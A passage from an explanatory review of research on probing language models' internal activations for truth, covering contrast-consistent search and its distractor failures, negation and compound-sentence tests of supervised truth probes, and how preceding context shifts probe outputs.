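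On Chinchilla, the three unsupervised methods (CCS, PCA and k-means) classified the sentiment of the reviews well when no random word was added. When "Banana" or "Shed" was added, accuracy fell to chance (50%). PCA and k-means mostly separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The CCS probes varied, but a substantial number identified the random word with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information.

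CCS can find the random word even though both texts in a pair end with it. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts the same output and have a high loss. But a probe has a low loss if it gives a high output to "positive. Banana" and "negative. Shed", and a low output to "negative. Banana" and "positive. Shed". Theorem 1 describes this kind of probe.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a linear probe could learn the combination of label and word by finding a direction along which the model represents it. They cite evidence from Samuel Marks that models do represent such combinations. CCS's usual precaution of subtracting the mean of all the "positive" texts doesn't remove the combination, because half of these texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so it averages out to zero. The subtraction leaves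 truth in place for the same reason.

The effect depended on the model and the task. T5-FLAN-XXL was less affected, although some of its CCS probes still found the random word. When Chinchilla had to identify the topic of a text, PCA and k-means found the right topic, while CCS found the topic with some seeds and the random word with others. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whichever feature accounts for the most variation in the activations.

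### Alice's opinion

The second experiment used a person's opinion, which, unlike a final "Banana", is something real datasets contain. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it gave Alice's view of whether the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The question "What do you think?" came next, and the text ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative".

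On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. Mentioning her opinion once was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions, such as "She says it's clearly positive", to show a similarly clear effect.

Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only have detected whether the two words, each either "positive" or "negative", were the same. The result therefore need not mean that the probe found a representation of Alice's beliefs.

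The third experiment avoided this problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the text in question. The task was to choose which of two topics a text was about, and half the texts were about companies. The prompt began with three worked examples. In the modified version, Alice was an anti-capitalist who avoided the word "company", so she answered correctly except when the topic was a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies but did well on the other topics. PCA and k-means still gave the correct topic.

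This effect has not carried over well to other models. T5-FLAN-XXL had high accuracy with both prompts. On T5-11B, the probes seemed to detect mainly whether a text was about a company. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on three other models.

Both experiments also have a design problem. In the third, the texts ended with "Alice says" followed by a choice. If Alice avoids the word "company", it is true that she says the wrong choice, so a probe that predicts this has correctly classified the sentence as written. The second experiment has a milder version of the problem, because the speaker of "I think it is positive" is in a world where everyone copies Alice. The results therefore don't clearly show that CCS found something other than truth. They do show that a researcher who wants the topic of a text may get Alice's answer instead, and can't tell this from the loss.

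### Small changes in wording

In their fourth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tried three prompts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, without adding a distraction. With the default prompt, they gave the model a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The second prompt added an instruction to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The third attributed both this instruction and the answers to a Professor Smith.

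On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the default prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detects knowledge should not depend on the choice of prompt. The argument isn't decisive, because the instruction in the prompt might change what the model computes, not just what the probe finds.

Laurito and colleagues used the same three kinds of prompt with Mistral 7B and a different set of claims, and their results help to separate these explanations. CCS was 66% accurate with the default prompt, 73% with the literal one and 76% with the professor one, but a supervised probe reached 81% with all three. The information was equally available each time, so the wording seems to have mainly affected how easily an unsupervised method could find it.

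### A probe that learned to spot "not"

Most of the contrast pairs so far differ in a label at the end. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, used pairs that match axiom D more closely, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers, using sentences about science and about companies.

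The probes had very low losses but were only 50% to 57% accurate, and 50% is the lowest accuracy CCS can get. The following table gives the results for three layers.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain sentences | Average output, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

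Only about half of the plain sentences were true, so a probe that tracked truth would have had an average output of about 0.5 on both the plain and the negated sentences. At the fourth layer from the end, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving nearly every plain sentence a value close to 1 and nearly every negated sentence a value close to 0. This is the simplest case of Theorem 1, in which h is 1 for every question. At the eighth layer from the end, the probe got its low loss from some other feature, which did not track truth either.

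Levinstein and Herrmann had normalised the activations in the same way as Burns and colleagues, which should have hidden the difference between plain and negated sentences. This may have failed because the probes in the table were small neural networks with a hidden layer of 100 units. Normalisation subtracts each group's mean, so the two groups have the same average activation. This makes it hard for a linear probe to separate them, but a probe with a hidden layer can use other differences. This can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes from the other set-ups they tried.

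### Would more axioms help?

A better normalisation might hide the word "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the problem would remain. Let x be a sentence, P any property of sentences, and Pr any probability function. Then:

Pr(x ∧ P(x)) + Pr(¬x ∨ ¬P(x)) = 1

A probe can pass the test by tracking whether a statement x is both true and has some other property P. The negation of "x is true and has P" is "x is false or lacks P", so their probabilities sum to 1. For example, let P be the property of being commonly believed, and let x be "Scandium has the atomic number 21", which is true but which few people have any view on. A probe might give x 0.03, the probability that it is both true and commonly believed, and give its negation 0.97, the probability that x is false or not commonly believed. These outputs sum to 1, but the probe wrongly classifies x as false.

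The example is somewhat artificial, because the probe has to apply a different rule to negated sentences. If it gave each sentence the probability that it was true and commonly believed, both outputs would be close to 0 for a true statement that few people believe, breaking the sum rule. The sum rule therefore excludes some features other than truth. But it would not exclude a probe that tracks what most people believe, at least on subjects where most people have a view, because people who accept a statement usually reject its negation.

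Adding more axioms excludes more rivals. If we add a fifth question to the four in the first table, "Are cats mammals and is Madrid in Spain?", there are 32 ways to answer all five. With a rule for "and", the first four answers determine the fifth, so only 16 remain. Each of these 16 describes a logically possible world, including one in which Madrid is not in Spain. The axioms of logic and probability hold in every possible world, so they can exclude incoherent sets of answers but can't distinguish the true answers from a coherent set of false ones.

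Farquhar and colleagues expect this problem to affect future methods too, because a model trained on internet text could predict it better by representing what other people believe, such as political groups, cultures and famous people. If one of these sets of beliefs is coherent, no axiom will separate it from the model's own beliefs. Burns argued in 2022 that there would be few enough such features for researchers to list them all and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues reply that models can represent a great many features, though they don't count how many of them are belief-like.

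A few labelled questions could narrow the list of candidate features. With 16 candidates, four questions would be enough to leave one if each eliminated half of those remaining. But labels can't separate two candidates that differ only on questions whose answers nobody knows, which are the questions CCS was meant for. Canavan and colleagues tried combining unsupervised methods with training on easier questions, hoping that what the model learned would extend to harder ones. The combination sometimes did better than other approaches, but not reliably.

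### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation to deal with distractions such as "Banana" and "Shed". They average the two activations in each contrast pair. Because one text in the pair is true and the other false, truth should roughly cancel out in the average, while a feature that both texts share, such as the word "Banana", remains. They then cluster the averages with an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, and normalise the activations of the "positive" and "negative" texts separately within each cluster.

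The table below shows why this works, using invented values for the number in the activation that represents the combination of label and random word.

| End of text | After subtracting the mean for the whole dataset | After subtracting the mean for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 | 0 |

Within the "Banana" cluster, every "positive" text has a value of 1, so subtracting the cluster's mean removes that value. The subtraction doesn't remove truth, because the cluster contains both good and bad reviews and "positive" is true only of the good ones.

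The researchers tested the method on Mistral 7B with film reviews, first using various pairs of random words and then using Alice's stated opinion. They trained 50 probes in each case. The figures are average accuracy on the reviews' sentiment.

| Distraction | Method | Usual normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
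| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster normalisation recovered much of the lost accuracy, except for PCA in the experiment with Alice. However, the original problem was less clear on this model. With the usual normalisation, most CCS probes classified the reviews no better than chance, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion.

The method can remove only features prominent enough to form clusters, and it needs a mix of correct answers within each cluster. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail when one answer is correct much more often than the other in the training data, and splitting a balanced dataset into small clusters could create this imbalance. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters of as few as five pairs. If good and bad reviews are equally common, five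 random reviews will all have the same sentiment one time in 16, and normalisation would then remove truth along with the distracting feature.

Cluster normalisation also barely changed the effect of prompt wording. With it, CCS was 65%, 74% and 76% accurate on the three prompts, nearly the same as without it. Laurito and colleagues say their method does not distinguish what a model knows from what a simulated character knows.

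### Checking a probe on four texts

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, wanted to check whether a probe's outputs remain consistent when a statement is replaced by one with the opposite meaning. Their aim was not to make CCS more accurate.

Each pair in the dataset has a harmful statement, usually a stereotype, and a safe one. Some pairs differ only by the word "not", while others are rephrased, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The rephrased pairs are contraries at best, since both statements could be false. Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four texts. Let a and b be the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and let c and d be the corresponding outputs for the harmful statement.

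The contradiction index, ac + bd, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. The index is 0.17 for outputs of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89. It would be 0.82 if the probe gave 0.9 to both "Yes" texts and 0.1 to both "No" texts.

The other measure, polar consistency, assumes that a probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so a should be close to d and b close to c. It equals ½[(a − d)² + (b − c)²], with a minus sign if the probe prefers the safe statement in the "Yes" texts but the harmful one in the "No" texts, or the reverse. A value close to zero is best, despite the name. But a probe that outputs 0.5 for every text also scores zero, so the measure is informative only together with the contradiction index and accuracy.

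This design prevents the failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found. In the dataset of direct negations, "not" appeared in 47.5% of the safe statements and 52.8% of the harmful ones, so a probe couldn't tell them apart by detecting the word. The researchers also replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models among the 16 tested, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Between directly negated and rephrased pairs, the two measures differed by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes therefore responded to what "not" means and not just to an extra word.

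These comparisons include only layers where the probe was at least 62.5% accurate, and selecting those layers required labels. Many layers did not qualify. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers reached 75% accuracy on the two main datasets, compared with 1.6% in smaller models.

Sadiekh and colleagues take their results as evidence of what a model believes internally, but safe and harmful are not the same as true and false. The safe statements are also the ones most people would consider acceptable to say. A probe that detected social acceptability could separate the two groups perfectly and get ideal scores on both measures, even if the model had no belief about whether the statements were true.

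### Do the contrast pairs do the work?

If the loss doesn't single out truth, we still need to explain why CCS often gets the right answers. Scott Emmons argued in 2023 that most of its accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, since simpler methods had done almost as well on the same pairs in Burns and colleagues' results.

Farquhar and colleagues' fifth experiment, which compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question, supports this. If two methods are each 80% accurate and make their errors independently, they should agree on 68% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). CCS and PCA always agreed more often than independent errors would predict. This is weak evidence, since some questions are easier than others and both methods use the same activations. However, PCA and k-means also did as well as CCS or better at most layers of Chinchilla, and their results varied less between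 seeds.

Farquhar and colleagues describe PCA as ignoring the consistency structure entirely, but that isn't quite right. Let X and Y be the positions of the two texts in a pair along some direction, after normalisation has made the average of each zero. PCA looks for the direction in which X − Y has the greatest variance, and Laurito and colleagues expand this as follows, where E means the average over all pairs:

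Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

The first two terms are large when X and Y are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore rewards the same two properties as the CCS loss. This explains why the two methods tend to find the same direction, so their agreement doesn't show that consistency is irrelevant.

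Fry and colleagues found that training a probe with a different loss, at a suitable setting, gives nearly the same weights as CCS. Schouten and Bloem rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix problem that can be solved directly, and got similar accuracy. Their version doesn't depend on random starting weights, which led some probes in the experiments above to detect a text's topic and others to detect Alice's answer.

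A more stable search can still find the wrong feature. PCA has no random starting weights, yet it separated prompts containing "Banana" from prompts containing "Shed". Contrast pairs make truth easier to find by removing most other differences between the two texts, but they preserve every feature that combines with the final label in the way truth does. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend testing any new method by adding known distractions to the prompts and measuring whether the probe predicts those instead of truth.

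## Truth probes tested on negated and compound sentences

A supervised probe learns from labelled sentences, so its task should be easier than that of contrast-consistent search. But a probe that accurately classifies sentences like those it was trained on can still fail on other kinds. Researchers have tested this by adding "not", "and" or "or" to sentences that a probe classifies well.

### Probes that ignore "not"

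In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true sentences from false ones using a language model's activations. Their 6,084 sentences covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth, to check that it worked on a subject it had not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b with a further 10,000 sentences about capital cities, and also got good results. They then tested both the probes and CCS on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

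The following table gives the accuracy on scientific facts. The probes in the last column were also trained on the affirmative facts and 550 negated sentences about companies.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The probe scored 37%, and reversing every answer would have raised this to 63%. The probe was therefore detecting something related to truth, but the relationship was reversed on negated sentences.

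The simplest explanation is that the probe mostly ignored "not". A probe that ignored the word completely would give a sentence and its negation the same output, so it would be right about the negation only when it was wrong about the original. With 82% accuracy on the original sentences, it would score 18% on the negated ones. The actual scores were higher than 18%, so "not" had some effect on the output, but often too little to change the answer.

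These scores also imply many inconsistent pairs. If a probe always gave opposite answers to a sentence and its negation, it would be right about both or wrong about both, so its accuracy on the sentences would equal its accuracy on their negations. A gap of 45 percentage points, as at the fourth layer from the end, means that the probe gave the same answer to both sentences in at least 45% of pairs. This figure is approximate because Levinstein and Herrmann negated only some of the facts. Labeling both sentences true violates axiom D, while labeling both false violates only the sum rule.

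Levinstein and Herrmann started with negation because formal theories of belief usually assign beliefs or credences to an algebra of propositions, a collection that contains not-p whenever it contains p. Anything we want to call a model's belief should therefore behave roughly as expected on negated sentences too.

The extra training data included the correct label for "The earth orbits the sun" and examples of negation, but the probes still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not elsewhere. However, negated sentences made up only about 3% of the new training set, so a probe that ignored "not" would have lost little accuracy in training. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, but doubt this would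 solve the underlying problem.

### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that a truth probe might instead detect how closely two terms are associated. A model might represent the association between "Paris" and "France", for example, whether or not the sentence contains "not". Close association goes with truth in affirmative sentences about cities, such as "The city of Paris is in France", but with falsehood in negated ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in France". A probe that detected association would therefore do well on the affirmative sentences and worse than chance on the negated ones.

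The probability a model gives a sentence shows the same reversal. For LLaMA 2 70B, this probability correlated with truth at 0.85 on affirmative sentences about cities and at −0.63 on negated ones. The model still gave France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in".

To fix this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements together with their opposites. Half the training sentences then contain "not", so association misleads the probe as often as it helps, and the probe has to rely on something else. This improved accuracy on other datasets. When the original sentences were about cities, most of the gain was on other sentences containing "not", such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'".

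A second pair of datasets gives better evidence, because neither contains "not". One consists of sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and the other uses "smaller" instead. Adding the "smaller" sentences to the training set improved accuracy on datasets unrelated to comparing numbers. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA 2, probes trained only on these number sentences classified more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish translations correctly.

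Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses this information. They asked it to label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and shifted its activations along a probe's direction while it processed false statements. They used mass-mean probes, whose direction runs from the average activation of the false training sentences to the average activation of the true ones. An effect of 0 means that the shift changed nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the effect was 0.77 for a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities and 0.85 when the training set also contained their negations.

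That is good evidence that the direction influences the model's answers, but it does not establish that the direction represents truth. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false labels, had an effect of 0.70 in the same model. Yet probes trained on that text were poor at telling true sentences from false ones, and did worse than chance on some datasets where the likelier sentences tend to be false. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why the direction learned from this text had such a large effect.

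### A direction for truth and a direction for polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out the geometry behind these failures. They used sentences on six topics together with their negations, and recorded the activations of LLaMA 3 8B at layer 12, where true and false sentences were furthest apart. The activation for a sentence was approximately:

activation ≈ m + tG + tsP

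Here m is the average activation for that set of sentences. The number t is 1 if the sentence is true and −1 if it is false, and s is 1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. P is a polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

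For affirmative sentences, the formula reduces to m + t(G + P). A probe trained only on these sentences learns the direction G + P, because its training data doesn't separate G from P.

The following example has two dimensions and invented numbers. After m is subtracted, the first coordinate is the position along G and the second is the position along P. Each probe multiplies the coordinates by its weights and adds the results, and a positive sum means "true". The first probe learns from the two affirmative sentences, so its weights are (1, 2). The second learns from all four sentences, so the polarity effects cancel out and its weights are (1, 0).

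| Sentence | Correct label | Position | Output, affirmative training | Output, training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | False | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The first probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. It labels both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, which violates axiom D. The first coordinate alone is enough to classify all four sentences correctly, so the errors come from the probe's direction rather than the activations.

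The size of the polarity effect determines how badly the first probe fails. If G and P are perpendicular and have lengths g and q, the output for a true negated sentence is g² − q², which is 1 − 4 = −3 in the example. If the lengths were equal, the output would be 0 for every negated sentence, and the probe could not distinguish true ones from false ones. If P were shorter than G, a probe trained only on affirmative sentences would also classify negated ones correctly.

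Bürger and colleagues measured separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher output than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false sentence ranks above every true one. G scored 0.98 on affirmative and negated sentences together. P scored close to 1 on affirmative sentences and close to 0 on negated ones.

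They also built a classifier around G, which was 94% accurate on topics outside its training set. But ordinary logistic regression was 95% accurate after training on the same equal mix of affirmative and negated sentences. The mix of sentences therefore seems to matter more than the special method, at least for new topics. (CCS, given the same sentences as unlabelled pairs, averaged 85%.)

### Good separation can still violate axiom D

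AUROC measures how often a probe scores a true sentence above a false one, so it doesn't depend on where the researcher sets the threshold for belief. Whether the probe satisfies axiom D does depend on that threshold. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to true affirmative sentences, 0.7 to false affirmative ones, 0.8 to true negated ones and 0.6 to false negated ones. Its AUROC is 1 within the affirmative sentences and within the negated ones. But every output is above 0.5, so with that threshold the probe accepts every sentence along with its negation, which violates axiom D.

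The classifier built by Bürger and colleagues made errors of this kind. It accepted about 200 false affirmative sentences about cities and rejected no true ones, although true and false sentences separated perfectly along G. They attribute this to a threshold that did not carry over from the other topics. The same thing happened with negated city sentences, where the classifier accepted "The city of Kalininskiy is not in Russia". It presumably also accepted the true statement that Kalininskiy is in Russia, since it rejected no true affirmative sentences about cities.

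### Which layers and which models?

The relative strength of G and P changes across a model's layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe on affirmative city sentences at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested it on their negations. From layer 4 to layer 10, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences but had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers did well on both.

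The formula above explains this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction for only about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture in *Truth is Universal* as a stage in the model's processing, which Bürger and colleagues happened to capture by choosing layer 12. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar change in LLaMA 2 13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated sentences were opposed in early layers, perpendicular a few layers later, and then aligned.

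A readout from an early layer may therefore be taken before "not" has had its full effect. This fits with Yoon and colleagues' work on negated questions, which found that the influence of "not" reached the last token only in the middle layers. If so, a violation of axiom D at layer 7 is weak evidence of what the model would answer.

But this can't explain the results for LLaMA 30b. Levinstein and Herrmann took activations from layers 52, 56 and 60 of its 60 layers, well past the middle, and their probes still did worse than chance on negated facts.

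Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated sentences to the language model rather than the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative sentences and tested them on their negations. The table shows the number of topics, out of six, on which the probes generalized to negated sentences.

| Model | Topics |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (base and chat) | 0 |
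| Llama 2 13B (base and chat) | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base and instruct) | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B instruct | 6 |

More capable models did better, and the choice of probe made little difference except in the weakest models. Bao and colleagues conclude that only capable models represent truth consistently across negation, and that even simple probes can find the truth direction where it exists. As a control, they also probed a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random parameters. On sentences about animals, those probes had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model, so the probes could not have created the truth direction by themselves.

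The conclusion about capability is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even if the probe barely beat chance. They also tested each model at only one layer. For Llama 3.1 8B this was about layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so a later layer might have given better results. The models all date from 2023 or 2024, and Bao and colleagues note that their hypothesis remains untested on more advanced ones.

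### Coherence in single attention heads

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, looked for beliefs in attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Most of the probes above read the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to. It contains everything the model has computed about the text so far, including its topic and whether it contains "not". Each attention head adds only a small part of that information. Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes on both the residual stream and attention heads, and judged the probes by Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

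In large models, the probes distinguished true from false sentences well, training on diverse data produced truth directions that held across subjects, and shifting the activations along these directions reliably changed the model's behaviour. Mendozza and Søgaard found only moderate coherence, which they measured with calibrated probes and by applying probes trained on one dataset to another.

Calibration matters because a probe's raw output need not be a probability. If a probe is calibrated, about 70% of the sentences it scores at 0.7 are true. It then makes more sense to ask whether its outputs for p and not-p add up to 1. The cross-dataset test checks whether the probe's direction still separates true from false sentences of another type, as in the experiments with negation.

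How often a probe violates axiom D depends on how its incoherence is distributed across sentences. Suppose one probe gives 0.95 to every true sentence and 0.15 to every false one. Each sentence and its negation then add up to 1.1, which is 0.1 too much, but the probe never accepts both. A second probe might be perfect on nine pairs out of ten and give 1 to both sentences in the tenth. Both probes have an average error of 0.1, but only the second violates D, in a tenth of cases.

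Mendozza and Søgaard describe the results for single heads as particularly encouraging. This may be because a head carries less unrelated information than the residual stream, so a probe has fewer features other than truth to pick up. But a model has many heads, and some will do well by chance, so researchers need to test the best ones on new sentences.

### "And", "or" and "exactly two"

Bürger and colleagues joined pairs of statements on the same topic with "and", such as one placing Al Ain City in the United Arab Emirates and one placing Jilin in China. They made each statement true about 71% of the time so that about half of the combined sentences would be true. Most of their sentences with "or" gave two alternatives, at most one of which was correct, such as Malacca being in Malaysia or Vietnam.

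A direction learned from simple affirmative and negated sentences also separated true from false compound sentences. Adding compound sentences to the training set improved the separation only marginally. The compound sentences revealed no third important direction beyond G and P. Bao and colleagues found that all four of their probes carried over from simple to compound sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, although on three of the topics the probes did clearly better on sentences joined by "and" than on those joined by "or".

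A probe can do well on these sentences even if the model does not combine the truth of the two halves according to the rules of logic. A probe that responded only to the second half of each sentence would still be right about 79% of the sentences with "and", because it would be right whenever both halves are true (50% of the sentences) and whenever the second half is false (another 29%).

A probe that responded to the number of true halves would do even better, as the following table shows.

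| True halves | Sentence with "and" | Sentence with "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Two | True | True |
| One | False | True |
| None | False | False |

A true sentence with "and" always has more true halves than a false one, and the same holds for sentences with "or". A probe that only counted true halves would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on each set, even though it ignored the difference between "and" and "or". Bao and colleagues used AUROC and tested the two sets separately, so their results can't rule out that their probe only counts true halves.

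Accuracy with a fixed threshold is harder to achieve, because a sentence with one true half should count as false with "and" but true with "or". Bürger and colleagues measured accuracy, and their classifier beat logistic regression and CCS on both kinds of compound sentence. The most direct test would take pairs of statements in which exactly one is true, join each pair once with "and" and once with "or", and check whether the probe accepts only the "or" version.

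Counting sentences test whether a probe relies on the shortcut of giving higher outputs when more parts of a sentence are true. One example from Poulis and colleagues is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". It combines five simple statements, two of which are true. If a third were true, the whole sentence would be false, but a probe using the shortcut would give it a higher output.

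At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe trained on simple city sentences did well on negated sentences and on sentences with "and", but much worse on counting sentences with five cities. Training on counting sentences with two cities did not help, and that probe's AUROC on the five-city sentences was 0.57. A probe trained directly on the five-city sentences reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained much information about whether these sentences were true, but not along the direction that worked for simpler ones.

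We would expect this if the probes respond to how many parts of a sentence are true, but there are other explanations. Poulis and colleagues think the difficulty comes from keeping track of intermediate results, and they found a similar decline in arithmetic when they added operations. The counting sentences are also longer. The experiment did not examine the models' own answers, so the models may not have known the count. In that case the failure is closer to a lack of logical omniscience than to a contradiction, since an agent can know where five cities are without having counted how many are in Germany.

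None of these scores directly tests axiom K. An agent that satisfies K and believes "p and q" also believes p and believes q. Testing this would require comparing a probe's output for each compound sentence with its outputs for the two halves, but the studies report averages over whole sets of sentences. A probe can be 90% accurate on simple sentences and on sentences with "and" yet accept some compounds whose halves it rejects.

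These tests also do not separate truth from common opinion. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial sentences cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed", and Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes detect an overlap of the two. Joining such sentences with "and" does not help, because if nearly everyone believes that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany, nearly everyone will also accept the combined claim.

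Compound sentences could be more useful on subjects where people disagree, because they could distinguish a probe that tracks majority opinion from one that tracks a single consistent set of beliefs. If 60% of people believe p and 60% believe q, as few as 20% may believe both. A probe that tracked majority opinion would then accept p and accept q but reject "p and q", as in the discursive dilemma.

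## Consistency when the context changes

Axioms D and K apply to the beliefs one agent holds at one time. Someone who believes on Monday that the post office is open, and on Tuesday reads a notice and believes it is closed, never held both beliefs at once and has violated neither axiom. What counts as one agent at one time is less clear for a language model. Its parameters stay the same between questions, but every readout also depends on the text before the question.

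Suppose a model affirms "The earth orbits the sun" in one conversation and denies it in another. If the conversations differ only in irrelevant details, this looks like a contradiction. If the second contains new evidence, the change may be justified. If the second began with an instruction to answer as an ancient astronomer, the model is playing a role, and the denial expresses the character's view.

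Strictly, not even the first case violates D, because the axiom applies to beliefs that an agent holds at the same time. It is a violation only if we assume that the model has a single set of beliefs across contexts. We assume this about people, but we have to test it for models. A contradiction within a single context and role would violate D even without this assumption.

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) tests models on puzzles in which formal rules determine what the evidence supports at each turn. It sorts the possible errors into dropping a belief the model should have kept, keeping one it should have changed, and reacting to irrelevant noise. Models without special training did badly. A model that accepts the evidence but not what follows from it violates axiom K, while reacting to noise does not by itself violate any axiom.

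### Premises before a sentence

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) measured how preceding text changes a truth probe's output. They compared the output for a sentence, called the hypothesis, with and without premises before it. They used two sizes of Llama 2 and two versions of OLMo 7B, one of them trained to follow instructions.

The first dataset, SNLI, describes pictures that the model isn't shown. For example, the premise might be that four children are playing in water, and the hypothesis that they are wet. The model has no earlier information about the picture, so its assessment has to come largely from the premise. The second dataset, EntailmentBank, covers school science, where the model may already have learned the answer. One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises, that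 New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, support "December" and contradict "June".

The researchers labelled each premise "correct" or "incorrect" in the text. In other versions, they replaced the premise with random letters or an unrelated premise, or removed it. They express four errors as multiples of the "premise effect", which is the change that a premise labelled "correct" makes to the hypothesis's probability.

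| Score | What comes before the hypothesis | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random letters | Any change from the output with no premise |
| E2 | An unrelated premise | Any change from the output with no premise |
| E3 | The premise, labelled "incorrect" | A change in the same direction as when the label is "correct" |
| E4 | The premise, labelled "incorrect" | Any difference from the output when the label is "correct" |

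Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe outputs 0.5 for a hypothesis on its own and 0.9 after a supporting premise. The premise effect is then 0.4. If random letters raise the output from 0.5 to 0.7, E1 is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. If the premise labelled "incorrect" raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, E3 is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and E4 is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

E3 and E4 reflect two incompatible ways to treat a premise. A reader who accepts the text's labels should not become more confident in a conclusion when a premise supporting it is labelled incorrect, so her E3 should be zero. A reader who ignores the labels and relies on her own opinion of the premise should respond the same way to both labels, so her E4 should be zero. The two scores always add up to at least 1, so nobody can score zero on both.

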